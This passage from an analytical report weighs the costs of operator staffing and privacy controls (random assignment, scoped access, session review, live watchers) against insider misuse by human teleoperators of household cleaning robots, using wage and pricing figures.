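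Language groups are rarely equal in size. Suppose one call in ten needs a Spanish speaker, and the company reserves two of its 14 operators for those calls. Average waits then rise for both groups, to two minutes for Spanish-speaking households and from 16 seconds to 32 for everyone else. If only four of the 40 employees speak Spanish, each would have to work 35 hours a week on duty to keep two available, compared with 24.5 for the average operator.

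Special clearances divide the staff in the same way. A company might allow only ten trained people to enter bedrooms or help with lifts, which would limit how many employees see residents at their most exposed. These calls would also be the slowest to be answered. Letting specialists take ordinary calls when they are free recovers much of the lost time, as long as the server still picks the operator for each call at random.

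Blind assignment is also least effective when there are few operators, so two small robot companies might do better to share a supervised pool than to run one each. Sharing would expose each company's customers to the other's staff, so it makes sense only if each operator's access is tightly limited.

### Prices and wages when each robot has its own operator

Tau assigns each robot one operator for the whole visit, so there is no queue to calculate. A second person for each robot would double the labour in every hour sold. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports a price of $60 for a weekly cleaning with two robots. If the visit lasts an hour, Tau still earns only $30 a robot, which was its launch price.

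San Francisco's minimum wage has been $19.61 an hour since July (San Francisco Office of Labor Standards Enforcement, *Historical San Francisco Minimum Wage Rates*, 2026), and employers seem to pay robot operators more. Insight Global's *Robotics Operator* (2025), an advertisement for contract work in the city, estimated pay of $22 to $28 an hour. 1X's *Operator, Data Collection (Swing Shift)* offers $28 to $51 an hour for a shift from 3 p.m. to 11.30 p.m.

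| Hourly wage | Left from $30 after one operator | Left from $30 after two people |
|---|---|---|
| $19.61, San Francisco minimum | $10.39 | −$9.22 |
| $22–28, Insight Global | $2 to $8 | −$26 to −$14 |
| $27–37, 1X day shift | −$7 to $3 | −$44 to −$24 |
| $28–51, 1X swing shift | −$21 to $2 | −$72 to −$26 |

Tau may pay its operators differently, but it can't legally pay them less than the minimum wage in the first row. What remains after wages has to cover the minivan, the staff who bring the robots, and the robots themselves. CBS News reports that each robot costs $50,000 to make. If a robot lasted three years and worked 20 paid hours a week, it would cost another $16 per paid hour. On these assumptions, the service loses money at $30 with one operator on the minimum wage.

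Tau can accept a loss because it also gets training data. In its policy, quoted by The Gadgeteer, Tau gives the recording as the reason "the service is priced the way it is." Ali Ansari, who runs the data company Micro1, estimates that robotics companies spend over $100 million a year on real-world training data, PYMNTS reports. Tau could treat a second wage as part of the cost of collecting data, but it would pay twice as much in wages for the same recording, because the watcher would add no footage.

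If Tau raised its prices instead, it would be unlikely to get a human cleaner's rate for a slow robot that leaves taps dripping, as the one in the magazine's trial did. Human cleaners in San Francisco charge an average of $85 an hour, according to the consumer site Angi, cited by Newsit. That would cover two operators at most of the wages above. Koch also told ABC7, in remarks that Maxam quotes, that many early customers had not used cleaners or had used them only occasionally, and these customers are probably the most sensitive to a higher price.

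Some robot work already uses two people. ResumeGeni's *Robot Teleoperator* (2026) reproduces an advertisement for a San Francisco pilot that assigns an operator and an observer to each of six robots. The observer watches the live feeds and resets the scene between tasks, and the two swap roles during the shift. The stated aim is to keep the robots running, so the observer is there for productivity rather than privacy. Both people must meet the same output targets, which gives the observer a reason to overlook shortcuts. The pilot shows that some companies will pay for a second person who speeds up the work.

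### Ranking the controls by cost

The ranking below is a judgement based on the example fleet, with one call per home per day. It assumes that each engineer-year costs $200,000, spread over three years, and that everyone else earns 1X's day-shift wages. The amounts of engineering time are guesses. Controls rank higher if they prevent misuse outright, cover every session and work against several kinds of insider.

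| Rank | Control | Assumed work | Monthly cost per home, 1,000 homes | Monthly cost per home, 10,000 homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Just-in-time sessions | 2 engineer-years | $11 | $1.10 |
| 2 | Scope enforced by the robot | 5 engineer-years | $28 | $2.80 |
| 3 | Random assignment without search | Half an engineer-year | $3 | $0.30 |
| 4 | Independent review of calls without a matching fault | 2 hours a day per 1,000 homes | $2 | $2 |
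| 5 | Second approver for rare actions, such as video exports | A quarter of an engineer-year and 5 minutes a day per 1,000 homes | $1.50 | $0.20 |
| 6 | Owner's approval of every call | A minute of the owner's time | $10 | $10 |
| 7 | Live watcher on 20 percent of calls | Two more people on duty per 1,000 homes | $16–22 | About the same |

Just-in-time sessions rank first because they remove nearly all of the access that standing permissions would allow. Limiting scope costs more than a watcher at 1,000 homes, but it covers every call and doesn't depend on a person staying alert. Its rank depends on the guesses more than any other control's does. If a company needed ten engineer-years to build it, or if it caused one job in ten to fail, random assignment would rank above it at a small company. A second approver costs very little but ranks fifth because it covers so few actions. It may still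 be the best choice for those actions.

The minute a day that an owner spends approving requests is worth about $10 a month at San Francisco's minimum wage. Owners who stop reading the requests would get little in return for that time, so it would be better for them to book sessions in advance or approve only unusual calls.

The watcher ranks last because deliberate misuse is rare. If it occurs in one call in 100,000, a random 20 percent of the fleet's calls would contain 0.73 cases a year. If watchers noticed half of them, the company would pay $197,000 to $269,000 a year to stop about one case every three years, or roughly $540,000 to $740,000 per case stopped. If the company could identify risky calls well enough that the watched 20 percent included every case, the cost would fall to between $108,000 and $148,000 per case stopped. These figures leave out the accidents watchers would prevent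 and the operators they would deter. Preventing accidents may alone justify a second person for a lift that could injure a frail resident.

### Cheaper substitutes

When an owner or relative operates the robot, the company's staff stay out of the session. If households took 20 percent of the calls, the fleet could run with 12 operators on duty instead of 14 and still answer in about 13 seconds. That would save as much in wages as watching another 20 percent of calls would cost. But a relative may be at work when a call comes in and is likely to break more dishes. Some relatives may also not fit the equipment, since 1X wants data-collection operators between 5 feet 4 inches and 6 feet tall for its custom gear, though the pilot that ResumeGeni lists uses game-style controllers, which many relatives could manage. Household operation is a poor substitute where the danger comes from someone in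 the family.

Recording sessions and reviewing a random sample later is cheaper than watching live. Reviewing 200 of the day's 1,000 calls at four times normal speed takes five hours, compared with 20 hours to watch them live, and costs $4 to $6 per home each month. It also does not delay the robots. If reviewers notice half of the misuse they see, each act of misuse has a one in ten chance of being caught, the same as when a random 20 percent of calls are watched live. On average, operators who are caught would already have misused their access nine times.

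Reviewing a session afterward can't stop an operator from using the robot to open a drawer, and it requires an archive of recordings that other insiders may want to view. The company could reduce that risk by keeping the video for only a few days, in case a reviewer finds something odd, and after that keeping only the robot's commands and a simplified drawing of the room.

Requiring an adult at home, as Tau does, costs the company almost nothing and shifts the expense to the customer. At the minimum wage, an hour at home is worth $19.61, which adds almost two-thirds to the price of a $30 visit. People can do other things in that time, though. The rule suits a booked visit better than a robot that may call at any time over ten hours. According to The Gadgeteer, a resident who stops Tau's robot loses the $30 unless the company chooses to refund it. This discourages residents from using the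 protection the rule provides. Refunding any visit stopped over privacy would be a cheap improvement.

The adult can't see the operator's screen, so the requirement works best alongside random review, which can reveal that a camera lingered on someone who was reading.

### Whether fewer controls would be better

A company can make a good safety argument for fewer controls. The same operators handle urgent problems and minor ones, such as a dropped spoon. If watchers on 20 percent of calls raise the load to 12 and the company hires nobody, the share of calls that wait more than a minute rises from 9 percent to about 35 percent, and a hot pan may fall during that wait. Customers who get slow help may also get hurt pushing a stuck robot themselves, or switch to a rival that answers sooner because it has no controls. The company with controls would then go out of business without having protected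 anyone.

The company can avoid most of that danger without dropping its controls. It can put urgent calls at the front of the queue. Even with 14 operators and a load of 12, someone finishes a call every 26 seconds on average when all are busy, so a rare urgent call would wait about 12 seconds on average. An operator whose robot is safely holding a plate could also leave it and answer at once. The controls at the top of the ranking add almost no delay, so the safety argument is mainly an argument against live watching and routine approvals.

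The commercial argument is harder to dismiss, because every extra cost hurts a young company. At NEO's price, keeping two more people on duty for a fleet of 1,000 homes would use the subscription revenue from 33 to 45 of them. The company would lose about the same amount if that many customers left over slow service or one leaked video.

Customers also cancel only over problems they notice. An owner can see the robot stand idle for an extra minute, but can't see the operator photograph the screen. If a company cuts whatever customers complain about, it will tend to keep response times short and let its privacy controls weaken until a leak becomes public. Cancellations may also miss harm to guests and cleaners who appear in the photographs, since they may not be subscribers.
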